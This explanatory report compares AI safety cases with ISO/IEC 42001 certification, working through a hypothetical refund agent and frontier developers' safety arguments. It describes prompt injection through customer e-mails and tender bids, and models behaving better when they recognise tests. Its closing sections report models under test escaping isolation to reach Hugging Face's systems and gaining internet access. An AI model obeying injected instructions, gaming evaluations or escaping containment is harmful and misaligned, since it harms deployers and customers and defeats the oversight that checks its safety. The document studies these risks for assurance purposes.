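# Safety cases for autonomous AI deployments and their relation to management-system standards

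## What do a safety case and a management-system certificate each claim?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A management-system certificate is an independent auditor's statement that how an organisation manages part of its work conforms to a published standard. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft, and companies in almost every trade hold certificates for quality, information security or environmental management. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that two leading AI developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have put safety cases into their safety policies. Auditors can also now certify an organisation's management of its AI work against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in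 2023.

A hypothetical example helps distinguish a safety case from a management-system certificate. A retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that act on the world, and this agent's most important tool sends money. The agent reads customers' e-mails, handles 100,000 cases a year, and may issue refunds of up to $200 without approval. If it paid the full $200 in every case, refunds would total $20 million a year.

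The retailer's managers might say in the agent's favour that it is safe enough for its job and that the company manages AI by an audited process. Either claim can be true while the other is false, though they can sound like the same reassurance.

Suppose first that the retailer really follows the audited process. It has an AI policy, a named owner for each system, a procedure for assessing risks, training records and regular reviews by senior management, and an outside auditor has found all of it in order. The staff who assessed the refund agent followed the procedure, but they overlooked that a stranger can send an e-mail containing text that the model treats as an instruction. Somebody finds a wording that produces a $200 refund on goods they never bought, and posts it online. The agent was unsafe even though the staff followed the process. The process may well help afterwards, because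 complaints about the agent reach its named owner. But that supports a claim about how the company will respond, and the managers had also made a claim about the agent itself.

Now suppose that the retailer has no AI policy, no reviews, and nothing for an auditor to look at, but that the engineer who built the agent is careful. She set up the payment software, which the model cannot alter, to refuse any refund without a matching order. She attacked the agent with hostile e-mails of her own and fixed what broke. She reads the ledger every morning. The agent may be perfectly safe enough for its job, and the company still manages AI by no process at all. (Whether the agent will be safe next year, when she has left and the supplier has changed the model, is another matter.)

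### An argument about one system

The usual definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence. It requires an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment" (quoted in Feakins and colleagues). A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. For the refund agent, the claim might be that losses from wrong refunds will stay below a sum the retailer has agreed to bear. The evidence might include the results of tests with hostile e-mails. The hard part would be showing that those e-mails are a fair guide to the ones real fraudsters will send. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram. They use the broader term "assurance case" for the same kind of argument about any property, such as security or fairness.

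According to *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a safety case should show that the operator has identified all the risks, has put suitable controls in place, and has a way to monitor whether the controls keep working. Independent assessors then typically examine the case and try to find flaws in it.

The word "acceptably" is important. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the English judge who led the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, endorsed the view of two York University safety researchers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly. They held that no system is absolutely safe, so a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename the documents "risk cases", but the Ministry of Defence later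 rejected the idea, according to Feakins and colleagues. The refund agent will sometimes pay the wrong person, even with safeguards in place. An honest safety case estimates this remaining risk, called the residual risk, and names whoever agreed to accept it.

A safety case can also be a bad guide to the system it describes. In *Safety Cases*, Wilkinson (2002), then an offshore safety official in Australia, drew on British experience with hazardous industrial sites. He reported that some well-managed installations had poor safety cases, while some poor installations had safety cases that made conditions look better than they were. This is why regulators inspect the plant as well as reading its safety case. The careful engineer in the example is like the operator of a well-managed installation with a poor safety case. Her agent may be safe, but other people have little reason to believe it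 until she writes down why.

### The same model in different deployments

A safety case for an AI system should cover a specific deployment, not just the model. The deployment includes the model and its tools, permissions, safeguards, users and purpose.

The losses a refund agent can cause depend on what surrounds its model. If the model only drafts replies and a clerk reads each one before sending it, a hostile e-mail produces a bad draft, which the clerk deletes. If the model can pay refunds of up to $200, the same e-mail can cost the retailer $200. If the model can also change the bank account to which refunds go, the e-mail might redirect other customers' money. If the model reads only forms filled in by the retailer's own staff, the fraudster has no way to reach it. The model is the same in all four cases, so a test of the model alone would give the same score each time, even though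 the possible losses range from nothing to a great deal.

The retailer also has a new deployment when the supplier replaces the model with a newer version, even if every permission and safeguard stays the same. The new version may be better at spotting fraud, but it may also be vulnerable to tricks that didn't work on the old one. The retailer can't tell from the old test results whether either is true.

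The early papers on safety cases for AI adopted this focus on a particular use. Feakins and colleagues quote two of the most influential. Clymer and others discuss harm from a system in "a particular setting", and Buhl and others discuss whether a system is safe enough "to deploy in a given way". Feakins and colleagues think that researchers have since read this too narrowly, as a check to carry out once the model is finished. They draw a comparison with aerospace, where an aircraft is safe to fly because its engineers made sound decisions throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence. They think a safety case should start when development starts and continue until the system is retired.

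That seems right for the developer, the organisation that makes the model, but it is awkward for the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to a particular use. The retailer did not train its model and cannot revisit the developer's training choices, so its safety case will have a gap there. The retailer can fill the gap with whatever the developer discloses, or make it less dangerous with limits that don't depend on the model. For example, if the payment software enforces the $200 ceiling, no single refund can exceed $200 however the developer trained the model, though the ceiling would not prevent a thousand bad refunds of $200 each.

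### A statement about an organisation

A management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and reviews by which an organisation directs one aspect of its work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards for such systems, and its *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* lists dozens of them, including standards for information security, adventure tourism and sustainable cocoa. ISO/IEC 42001 is listed as a standard that contains requirements rather than advice, so an organisation can seek certification against it. ISO describes it as suitable for any entity that develops, provides or uses AI-based products or services, which would include both the retailer and the company that made its model.

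Certification requires a third-party audit. Independent certification bodies, not ISO, carry out these audits and issue the certificates. Some certification bodies have accreditation from a national body that vouches for their competence.

The auditor's statement is very unlikely to include a verdict on the refund agent, because ISO's drafting rules forbid the committees that write management-system standards to include "product or service specifications, test methods, performance levels" (ISO, 2021). The committee behind ISO/IEC 42001 therefore could not have set a maximum rate of wrong refunds or prescribed a test for hostile e-mails. The standard can require the retailer to have a process for assessing risk, but the retailer decides how much risk is tolerable in a refund agent.

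ISO has acknowledged this limit for its older standards. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), explains that the quality-management standard ISO 9001 defines requirements for an organisation's management system, not for its products. Certification should give customers confidence that the organisation can consistently deliver what they asked for, but it does not guarantee that every item will conform. ISO and IAF take the same position on ISO 22000, a standard whose purpose is safety. According to their *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000*, certification of a food safety management system does not certify the food, and does not mean that the company will never have to recall any.

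Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, holds one such certificate, for ISO/IEC 42001. According to AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, it covers the company's AI management process for a specified list of services. AWS also warns customers that they are not "automatically certified by association", so the retailer cannot claim the certificate as its own if it builds its refund agent on AWS. AWS itself cannot apply the certificate to services that are not on the list.

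Some management systems deal more directly with the safety of particular operations. A safety management system is used to find and control safety risks, and the law requires one in several transport industries. In European aviation, an organisation must identify the hazards its activities pose, act to reduce the risks, and verify that each action worked, according to *Safety Management System and Management System* by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. This verification can provide some of the evidence a safety case needs. But the duty to verify applies to the organisation across all its activities, and meeting it does not by itself produce an argument about one aircraft or one piece of software.

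### Where the two came from

Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated earlier Acts. It requires operators to hold a licence, and the duty to write a safety case comes from that licence. According to ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

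Other industries followed, mostly after disasters. An explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a chemical accident at Seveso in Italy followed two years later. By 1984 British manufacturers handling dangerous substances had to submit a written safety report. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, 2018). The Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of its procurement in 1996. A review of the practice by Sujan and colleagues covered six industries: nuclear, petrochemicals, railways, defence, civil aviation and cars.

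The safety case suited goal-setting regulation, which Wilkinson contrasts with prescriptive regulation using two old British rules about machinery. Under prescriptive regulation, the regulator chooses the precaution. Regulations of 1965, for example, barred anyone from using a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act 1961 instead set a goal, that "every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", and left the factory owner to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them. A goal-setting regulator needs some way to check that the operator has met the goal, and the safety case provides it. British operators have to show that they have reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which means that precautions should be in proportion to the risk, taking cost into account.

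The regulator can refuse a weak safety case and prohibit the activity. Wilkinson explains that once the regulator accepts a case, the operator's own description of its precautions becomes binding, and departing from it is an offence.

Management-system standards grew out of quality control in manufacturing and trade. Britain introduced a quality standard called BS 5750 in 1979, and the first ISO 9001 drew heavily on it in 1987, according to the certification company Amtivo. ISO (2026) launched a new edition of ISO 9001 in September 2026 and called it the world's most widely used quality management standard. As the number of management-system standards grew, ISO gave them a common structure, with identical clause numbers, clause titles and core text, so that a company could run one management system to satisfy several standards. ISO/IEC 42001 has this structure, so a company that already holds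 an ISO 9001 certificate would recognise much of its layout.

Both traditions leave the organisation to choose its own methods, but they differ in who decides whether the result is good enough. Under a British safety case regime, a regulator judges whether the risk at a particular plant is low enough, whereas an auditor working to a management-system standard judges whether the organisation has and follows the processes the standard requires.

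The British safety reports of 1984 had to describe the site's management system as well as its dangerous substances. Wilkinson thought any safety case flawed if it dealt with the technical side at the expense of the managerial one, because disasters almost always involve failures of both. So there is good precedent for using facts about management as evidence in an argument about one system. It is much less clear that a certificate for the whole company can serve as evidence about the refund agent. Before giving the agent access to the payment system, the retailer would need to know how to argue that it is safe enough, what a certificate would add to that argument, and whether the two can work together for an agent that acts without approval.

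## How is a safety case for an AI deployment built?

The retailer's engineers do much of the work before they write an argument. They have to work out what the refund agent may do, what could go wrong, and how much harm the company will tolerate. Then they state a claim, break it into smaller claims, and attach evidence to each. They write down their assumptions, look for reasons they might be wrong, and give the case to a reviewer. When the agent changes, they revise the case. A failed test can send them back to any earlier step.

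### Scope, hazards and acceptable risk

The scope specifies which deployment the safety case covers. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) ask at this point for descriptions of the whole system, the environment where it will operate, and the machine-learned component with its inputs and outputs.

For the refund agent, the engineers would name the model version, list the agent's tools and set its operating limits. The agent may issue one refund per case, of up to $200, and only to the card that paid for the order. A clerk must approve anything larger. The payment software enforces these limits. Hawkins and colleagues add that engineers should also consider the people around the system, including their tendency to trust a machine too much. For example, a clerk who has approved many sensible requests may stop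 reading new ones closely.

The next step is to list the hazards, meaning the situations that could lead to harm. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a satellite that carries a neural network for spotting wildfires and alerting the emergency services. The network might miss a fire, or report one that doesn't exist and draw firefighters away from a real one. The refund agent has at least four hazards. It might pay refunds that the retailer's policy doesn't allow, show one customer's data to someone else, refuse customers who deserve a refund, or make mistakes that nobody notices in time to correct.

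It is hard to know when such a list is complete. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases rely on a full list of hazards before operation starts, but developers discover many of an AI system's capabilities and weaknesses only by testing it in realistic conditions. The retailer's staff once overlooked the danger of instructions hidden in e-mails, and they may have overlooked other dangers.

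The engineers also need to set an acceptable level of risk, which they can't derive from the argument itself. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing it on the performance of an existing system, existing safety standards, or the views of people who know the setting well. The requirements for the wildfire satellite allowed no more false alarms than the current alert service, which averaged 52 a month. To limit missed fires, they set a fixed target of identifying 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captured.

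The retailer decides to accept unauthorised refunds in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. At 100,000 cases a year, that means fewer than ten, costing less than $2,000 in total. A yearly rate can conceal heavy losses in a single day, though, if hundreds of people copy one fraudster's wording. The retailer should therefore also limit the total the agent can pay in a day.

### Claims, evidence and assumptions

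The top claim must be falsifiable. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that someone can assess as true or false. "The refund agent is safe" hardly meets this definition, because people could keep disagreeing about what would refute it. A better top claim is "The refund agent's harm is acceptable within stated limits", which can be assessed once those limits are written down.

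A safety case can also be too specific too soon, a mistake that the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, 2021) calls "jumping ahead". For example, an author might claim that a machine has interlocks when the reader wants to know whether the risk of injury has fallen. The retailer would make the same mistake if its top claim were that the agent has a fraud filter.

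Engineers often break the top claim down by hazard, with one subclaim for each. This works only if they have found all the serious hazards. They could establish all four subclaims about the refund agent and still miss that it insults customers, or makes written promises that the retailer has to honour. So they also need to claim that the four subclaims together cover every serious harm. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls this kind of claim a side claim. It often leaves side claims out of its outlines for brevity, but says a real safety case would have to state and justify them.

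Evidence supports the lowest-level claims and should bear on them as directly as possible. The Working Group calls evidence about a process "indirect" when the claim is about a product, and notes that people often find indirect arguments unconvincing on their own. A certificate for the retailer's management system would be indirect, though it might give a reviewer some reason to trust the test records.

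Some claims will have no evidence, because the engineers can't get any or have chosen to rely on somebody else. They should record these claims as assumptions. The retailer might assume, for example, that its supplier will give notice before changing the model. This assumption is shaky, since Lee and colleagues warn that proprietary models can change without notice, but recording it lets a reviewer ask what would happen if it were false.

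The Working Group also describes how to build an argument from the bottom up, starting with the available evidence. A retailer tempted to start from its supplier's test results risks claiming only what those results happen to support, which may not be what it needs to know before letting the agent spend money.

### The refund agent's argument

Here is an outline of the refund agent's case. Both the agent and the evidence are invented. Each subclaim has one piece of evidence and one defeater, though a real case would have many more of both. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might be wrong.

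- Top claim: The harm that the refund agent does to the retailer and its customers is acceptable within the limits below.
  - Subclaim 1: The agent issues unauthorised refunds in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases.
    - Evidence: Testers sent a mixture of ordinary and hostile e-mails to a copy of the system, and the rate of unauthorised refunds stayed below the limit.
    - Defeater: Real fraudsters may use tricks that the testers did not think of.
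  - Subclaim 2: The agent does not reveal a customer's data to anyone else.
    - Evidence: Testers confirmed that the agent can open only the records belonging to the e-mail address it is answering.
    - Defeater: A fraudster may be writing from a customer's stolen e-mail account.
  - Subclaim 3: The agent wrongly refuses customers no more often than the clerks who used to do the job.
    - Evidence: Senior staff reviewed a sample of old cases and found no more wrongful refusals by the agent than by the clerks.
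    - Defeater: The sample includes few customers who write poor English, and the agent may refuse them more often.
  - Subclaim 4: Staff detect the agent's errors and reverse them within a time the retailer has set.
    - Evidence: Managers planted known errors among the agent's decisions, and staff found and corrected them in time.
    - Defeater: The staff knew about the exercise and checked more carefully than usual.

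Subclaim 3 rules out an agent that refuses every refund request. Such an agent would never issue an unauthorised refund, so it would pass if the retailer judged it on fraud alone.

The four pieces of evidence differ in strength. The evidence for subclaim 2 concerns a limit in ordinary software, which behaves the same way every time. The evidence for subclaim 1 concerns how a model responds to people who are trying to fool it, and supporting a rate as low as 1 in 10,000 takes a great many tests. Subclaim 4 offers some protection if any of the others is false, but the amount depends on which one. The retailer can pay a customer whom the agent wrongly refused and may be able to recover a wrong refund, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's home address to a stranger.

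### Defeaters, review and upkeep

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three main types of defeater. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself. If last year's ledger shows 15 unauthorised refunds in 100,000 cases, then subclaim 1 was false last year, however good the test results were. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for example by showing that the testers used an older version of the model. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the inference from the evidence to the claim, even if the evidence is sound. The Working Group gives the example of a car travelling at 80 miles per hour. The driver seems to be breaking the speed limit, but that doesn't follow if the road is private.

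The stolen e-mail account is an undercutting defeater. The database works exactly as the testers found, and a stranger reads the customer's data anyway.

Once the engineers find a defeater, they can change the system, gather more evidence, narrow the claim, or accept the doubt as residual risk. For example, they could have the agent leave addresses and card numbers out of its replies, so that a thief with a stolen account learns less. They could also collect more e-mails in poor English and repeat the comparison with the clerks. No test will rule out tricks that nobody has thought of, but a daily limit on payments would reduce the damage from them, and a named manager would have to accept the remaining risk.

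People who build a system usually believe too readily that it works. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter assurance cases, tries to counter this confirmation bias by requiring authors to search for defeaters and record how they answered each one. Authors can also write counter-cases, which are arguments for the opposite conclusion, as *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes. The retailer, for example, might ask one engineer to argue as persuasively as possible that people will steal money through the refund agent.

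Someone else should then review the case. The Working Group recommends doing this in stages. Reviewers first make sure they understand the argument, then check its structure for circular reasoning, unsupported claims and important steps left unstated. They challenge the reasoning only after these checks. If the case fails an early stage, they may as well stop, since an argument can look weak merely because it is badly explained. Reviewers also need to audit the evidence by opening the test reports and checking that the results are there.

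Several of the weaknesses on the Working Group's list could easily appear in a safety case for an AI agent. Test results may come from a previous version of the software. Two pieces of evidence may look independent but share a flaw, for example if the same firm wrote the hostile e-mails for both. A claim may also be too narrow to be useful, such as the Working Group's example, "The system is safe on Tuesdays". The Working Group wants reviews to start early in a project and thinks the people who know a system best are often the hardest to convince.

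The case also needs an owner who will reopen it when the model, the tools or the fraudsters' methods change. Few published safety cases for AI provide for this. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that at most 10% linked their claims to monitoring and management decisions after deployment.

### Two ways to draw the argument

An outline is enough for four subclaims, but a large safety case may have hundreds, which engineers usually draw as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York developed one of the two main notations for these diagrams, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in the early 1990s. It has six principal elements.

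| Element | Symbol | Contents | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | Unauthorised refunds occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the subclaims support the claim above them | Argue over each hazard in turn |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | The report on the hostile e-mails |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Information that fixes what a claim means | The retailer's refund policy |
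| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement deliberately left without support | The supplier gives notice before changing the model |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | A reason for choosing a claim or strategy | Ten wrong refunds would cost at most $2,000 |

Two kinds of arrow connect these elements. Solid-headed arrows run from a claim to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run to context, assumptions and justifications. Since 2021 the standard has also included a dashed arrow for a challenge to any part of the argument, and a cross for a part that a challenge has defeated.

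The York researcher Tim Kelly devised a six-step method for drawing the diagram from the top down. The safety-case author states a goal, defines the terms it depends on, chooses a strategy for supporting it, and explains the basis for that strategy. The author then writes the subgoals the strategy requires and repeats the process for each. The sixth step is to attach evidence once a goal is specific enough for evidence to settle it.

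The other notation is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which the company Adelard developed. Its three main elements are the claim, which corresponds to GSN's goal, the evidence, which corresponds to GSN's solution, and the argument, which is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. CAE also offers five standard kinds of argument, called blocks. Authors who keep to these blocks have less room to invent steps that don't follow.

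The refund agent's case could use all five blocks. Decomposition splits the top claim into the four subclaims. Concretion makes a vague claim precise, as when "few unauthorised refunds" becomes "fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases". Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing. The testers attacked a copy of the system, so the engineers need a side claim that the copy behaves like the original. Calculation gives the $2,000 ceiling on losses. Evidence incorporation attaches a test report to the claim it supports.

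A diagram's main advantage over prose is that reviewers can find the argument. The Working Group complains that reviewers of assurance cases too often have to do "industrial archaeology" before they can criticise anything. In a diagram, they can easily spot a claim with nothing under it or a test report that supports no claim. Software can find some of these faults, along with circular arguments, which GSN's rules forbid.

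But software that checks a diagram's structure cannot determine whether the testers' e-mails resembled those of real fraudsters, or detect a hazard missing from the diagram. The Working Group states that using GSN does not make an argument true. A neat diagram with evidence under every claim may look more complete than it is.

### Published structures for AI

The retailer can use an existing method, AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues published. It takes the developers of a machine-learned component through six stages. In the first two, they define the component's role in the safety of the whole system and turn that role into requirements for the model. In the other four, they justify their data, training, verification and deployment of the model. At each stage, they produce a section of the safety argument, which they draw in GSN.

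AMLAS is most useful for getting from a hazard to something that engineers can measure. In one of its examples, a self-driving car has to identify pedestrians when it is 50 metres from a crossing. The network's job is to draw a box around each pedestrian, so the requirement becomes that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that would contain the person. AMLAS also makes engineers plan for the model's mistakes. A pedestrian detector that is only 80% accurate on a single camera frame can still be useful if the car goes by the majority of several frames. (This helps only if the detector doesn't make the same mistake on every frame, which the engineers would also have to show.)

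The 2021 guidance offered only short illustrations, with case studies to follow. A year later, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied the method to a component that detects pedestrians for emergency braking, and counted 34 items of safety evidence that the process calls for. Habli and colleagues report a medical application, in which a model had learned to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 35% of cases it recommended a large, sudden change in the dose of a blood-pressure drug, compared with 3% for the clinicians who had treated the same patients. Following AMLAS, the researchers gave the model information about changes in dose, added a penalty for large ones, and retrained it. The rate fell to 8%, which was still more than twice the clinicians' rate. Anyone writing a safety case for the model would have to explain why that was acceptable.

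The retailer can use only part of AMLAS because it did not choose the training data or train the model. AMLAS also focuses on models trained on labelled examples before deployment, especially those that sort things into categories. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to models that learn from rewards. Neither version was designed for a general-purpose language model with access to a payment system.

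The BIG argument of Habli and colleagues is broader and includes AMLAS as one of its parts. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The argument is balanced in weighing safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness, integrated in connecting ethical and social reasoning to technical evidence, and grounded in established safety practice, such as starting from hazards. At the top is an ethical argument that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are shared fairly among everyone affected. Below it is an argument about the whole system, and below that are arguments about the models. AMLAS covers models with a specific purpose, while a separate part covers general-purpose models and draws on the arguments that frontier developers have begun to make.

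This would improve the refund agent's case. The outline mentions possible unfairness to people with poor English only as a doubt about a sample. But the agent could match the clerks' average even if most of its wrongful refusals went to that group. Under the BIG argument, the retailer would have to make a claim about fairness near the top of the case and find evidence for it.

Habli and colleagues aim to explain how a whole safety argument fits together, but they don't apply all the parts to any single system. They illustrate the ethical part with a robot that helps people dress, the system part with the wildfire satellite among others, and the part on general-purpose models with a government evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They acknowledge an urgent need for case studies on actual AI systems.

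Lee and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency, sort the claims, arguments and evidence in the studies they reviewed into types, and combine them into four reusable patterns in CAE form. The first is for systems whose hazards are discovered through testing, and the second is for systems that change often. The third is for meeting numerical limits, which would suit subclaim 1. The fourth is for showing that a system is no worse than an existing one when nobody knows the right answers, which would suit subclaim 3. Lee and colleagues found that authors who argue by comparison often fail to establish whether the existing system was acceptable. The retailer should therefore check how good its clerks were before using them as the standard.

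Lee and colleagues tried the comparison pattern on a pilot system for evaluating government tenders. Two human reviewers normally score each bid, and in the pilot the language model GPT-4o replaced one of them. On 200 synthetic tenders, the rate of inconsistency was 2.8% between a human and the AI, and 3.0% between two humans. They had set a limit of 5%, and they concluded that the government could safely adopt the system.

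That conclusion seems too strong. The difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than one tender in 200, which is too small to show that the AI did better. The 5% limit is also an odd test of a claim to be "at least as safe" as two humans, since a pair with an inconsistency rate of 4.9% would have passed. Two reviewers can also be consistent by agreeing on the same bad score. The reported measurements covered agreement, fairness and the quality of the reviewers' reasons, but not whether a supplier could win a contract by hiding instructions to the model in its bid, which is another form of the retailer's problem.

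The tender system also only advised a human colleague, while the refund agent sends money by itself. Neither Lee and colleagues nor the York researchers tested their structures on a language-model agent that does anything similar. The retailer could borrow their templates but would have to work out how they apply to an agent with a payment tool.

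## What arguments do frontier AI developers make for deploying their models?

The retailer's safety case doesn't cover how the model was trained, and only the developer can supply that part. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, must also make their own safety arguments, which are harder to make. The retailer knows what its agent is for and can estimate the damage in dollars, whereas a frontier developer may release a model to millions of people who will use it for almost anything. The developer's safety policy mostly concerns catastrophes, such as large cyberattacks or help with biological weapons.

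*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case in which the risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Nobody can check this limit by running a great many cases, as the retailer can with a limit of 1 in 10,000 refund cases, so the developer's safety case depends far more on argument.

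### Four types of argument

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and three co-authors sorted the arguments a developer might make into four types. Feakins and colleagues note that researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later built directly on this work.

The simplest type is the inability argument, in which developers claim that the model could not cause the harm even if someone tried to use it to do so. In a safeguards argument, they claim that measures outside the model would prevent the harm even if the model were capable of causing it. In a trust argument, they accept that the model could cause the harm but claim that it won't, because it reliably behaves as they intend. The last type, deference, was meant for a future in which AI systems judge risks better than people do. Developers would rely on AI advisers that had proved credible and vouched for the new system.

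The retailer can't use an inability argument for its refund agent, because paying out money is the agent's job. Its engineers make a safeguards argument when they point to the payment software, which blocks any refund over $200. Claiming that the model is never fooled by a hostile e-mail would be a trust argument. Asking a second model to read and approve the safety case would be a crude form of deference.

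Clymer and his co-authors expected developers to begin with inability arguments and to need the other types as their models grew more capable. In 2024 inability arguments were often enough. Buhl and colleagues pointed out that developers' safety policies already contained one implicitly, since a developer would test a model for certain dangerous capabilities and take extra precautions only if it found them. Inability arguments are attractive because the developer doesn't need to understand why the model behaves as it does, as long as it knows what the model can't do.

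### From a threat scenario to a test result

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) presents a full inability argument for cyberattacks in CAE notation. Its top claim is that the model lacks the capabilities that would make its cyber risk unacceptable, and four steps connect this claim to a set of test results.

The developer first describes the threats, stating who might use the model, against what target, and with what result. In an invented example, a criminal with little training uses the model to break into a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. The developer also needs a side claim that its list leaves out no serious threat, just as the retailer needed one for its four hazards.

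Testers can't have a model attack a real hospital, so the second step is to choose proxy tasks for the difficult parts of the scenario. For example, they might ask the model to break into a practice network they have set up. The practice network must be no harder to break into than the hospital's, so that a model that fails the test would presumably fail against the hospital too.

The third step is to set the conditions of the test, such as which tools the model has, how long it may work and how many attempts it gets. These should be at least as favourable to the model as any the criminal could arrange, because a model that fails in ten minutes without tools may succeed if it has tools and a day to work.

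Finally, if the model fails the proxy tasks under generous conditions, the developer infers that it could not carry out the hospital attack. If the same holds for every other threat on the list, the top claim follows.

Each step has obvious defeaters. The developer may have missed a threat, the practice network may have been harder than it looked, or users may find better ways to run the model after its release. Buhl and colleagues address the last problem by building a buffer into their sketch, which allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and tools and a certain amount of further training. Once these gains use up the buffer, the developer has to write a new safety case.

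Feakins and colleagues find a fault in how the template handles the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". The template supports this claim directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. That argument would need to explain why the system's failure at some set of tasks amounts to "no risk", which would be hard to do.

### What happened as models improved

The inability argument weakens as models improve, and it no longer holds for some models and some harms. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. No developer could claim that such a model is unable to attack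 a hospital. A developer might still make an inability argument about a different harm or a much smaller model.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for a different argument once a model reaches the lower threshold, "High". Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy such a model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

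Growing capability has also weakened trust arguments, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in deployment. Deference arguments share this weakness. More capable AI advisers may understand a new system better, but a developer would need a trust argument to justify relying on their reports.

Safeguards arguments depend on the safeguards working. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models crossed the boundaries meant to isolate them and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This broke the assumption that a model under test stays inside the test environment. Safety case authors can easily leave that assumption unstated, because testing seems to happen before a system can hurt anyone. A safety case for releasing these models would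 not have covered the harm to Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible.

In a later incident of the same kind, a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

### What developers publish

Buhl and colleagues provide a standard for judging developers' documents. A full safety case must conclude that one particular system is safe enough. Most large developers have a safety framework, a policy for managing the risks of all their frontier models. A developer that bases a safety case on a model's compliance with its framework must also explain why compliance makes the risk acceptable, including why it set its thresholds where it did.

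OpenAI has gone furthest in adopting the vocabulary of safety cases. It had a safety cases programme, co-led by Jasmine Wang, according to a letter from former employees Korbak, Wang and Balesni (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). On 28 September 2026, during the pause, the company published guidelines on what such cases should contain. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, may continue. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

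*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the review under the guidelines would work. The training team writes the case, which has to cover how the team trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A colleague from outside that team then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case goes next to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any one of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid. If somebody discovers a problem that might undermine the case, such as a new security flaw, the company has to activate a plan to pause every affected run at once.

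A written dissent resembles the counter-case that some assurance researchers recommend, and few published safety cases for AI provide for a pause of this kind. But the guidelines are instructions for writing a safety case, and OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them. Much of their content also concerns the organisation, such as who reviews a case, who can stop a run, and whose performance review suffers if it goes badly. An auditor of a management system would look for this sort of thing. (OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its policy for complying with AI laws, lists ISO 42001 among the standards that informed it.) A reader who learned that the company had followed every instruction would know that people had debated the run, but would need to read the case itself to find out whether the run was safe.

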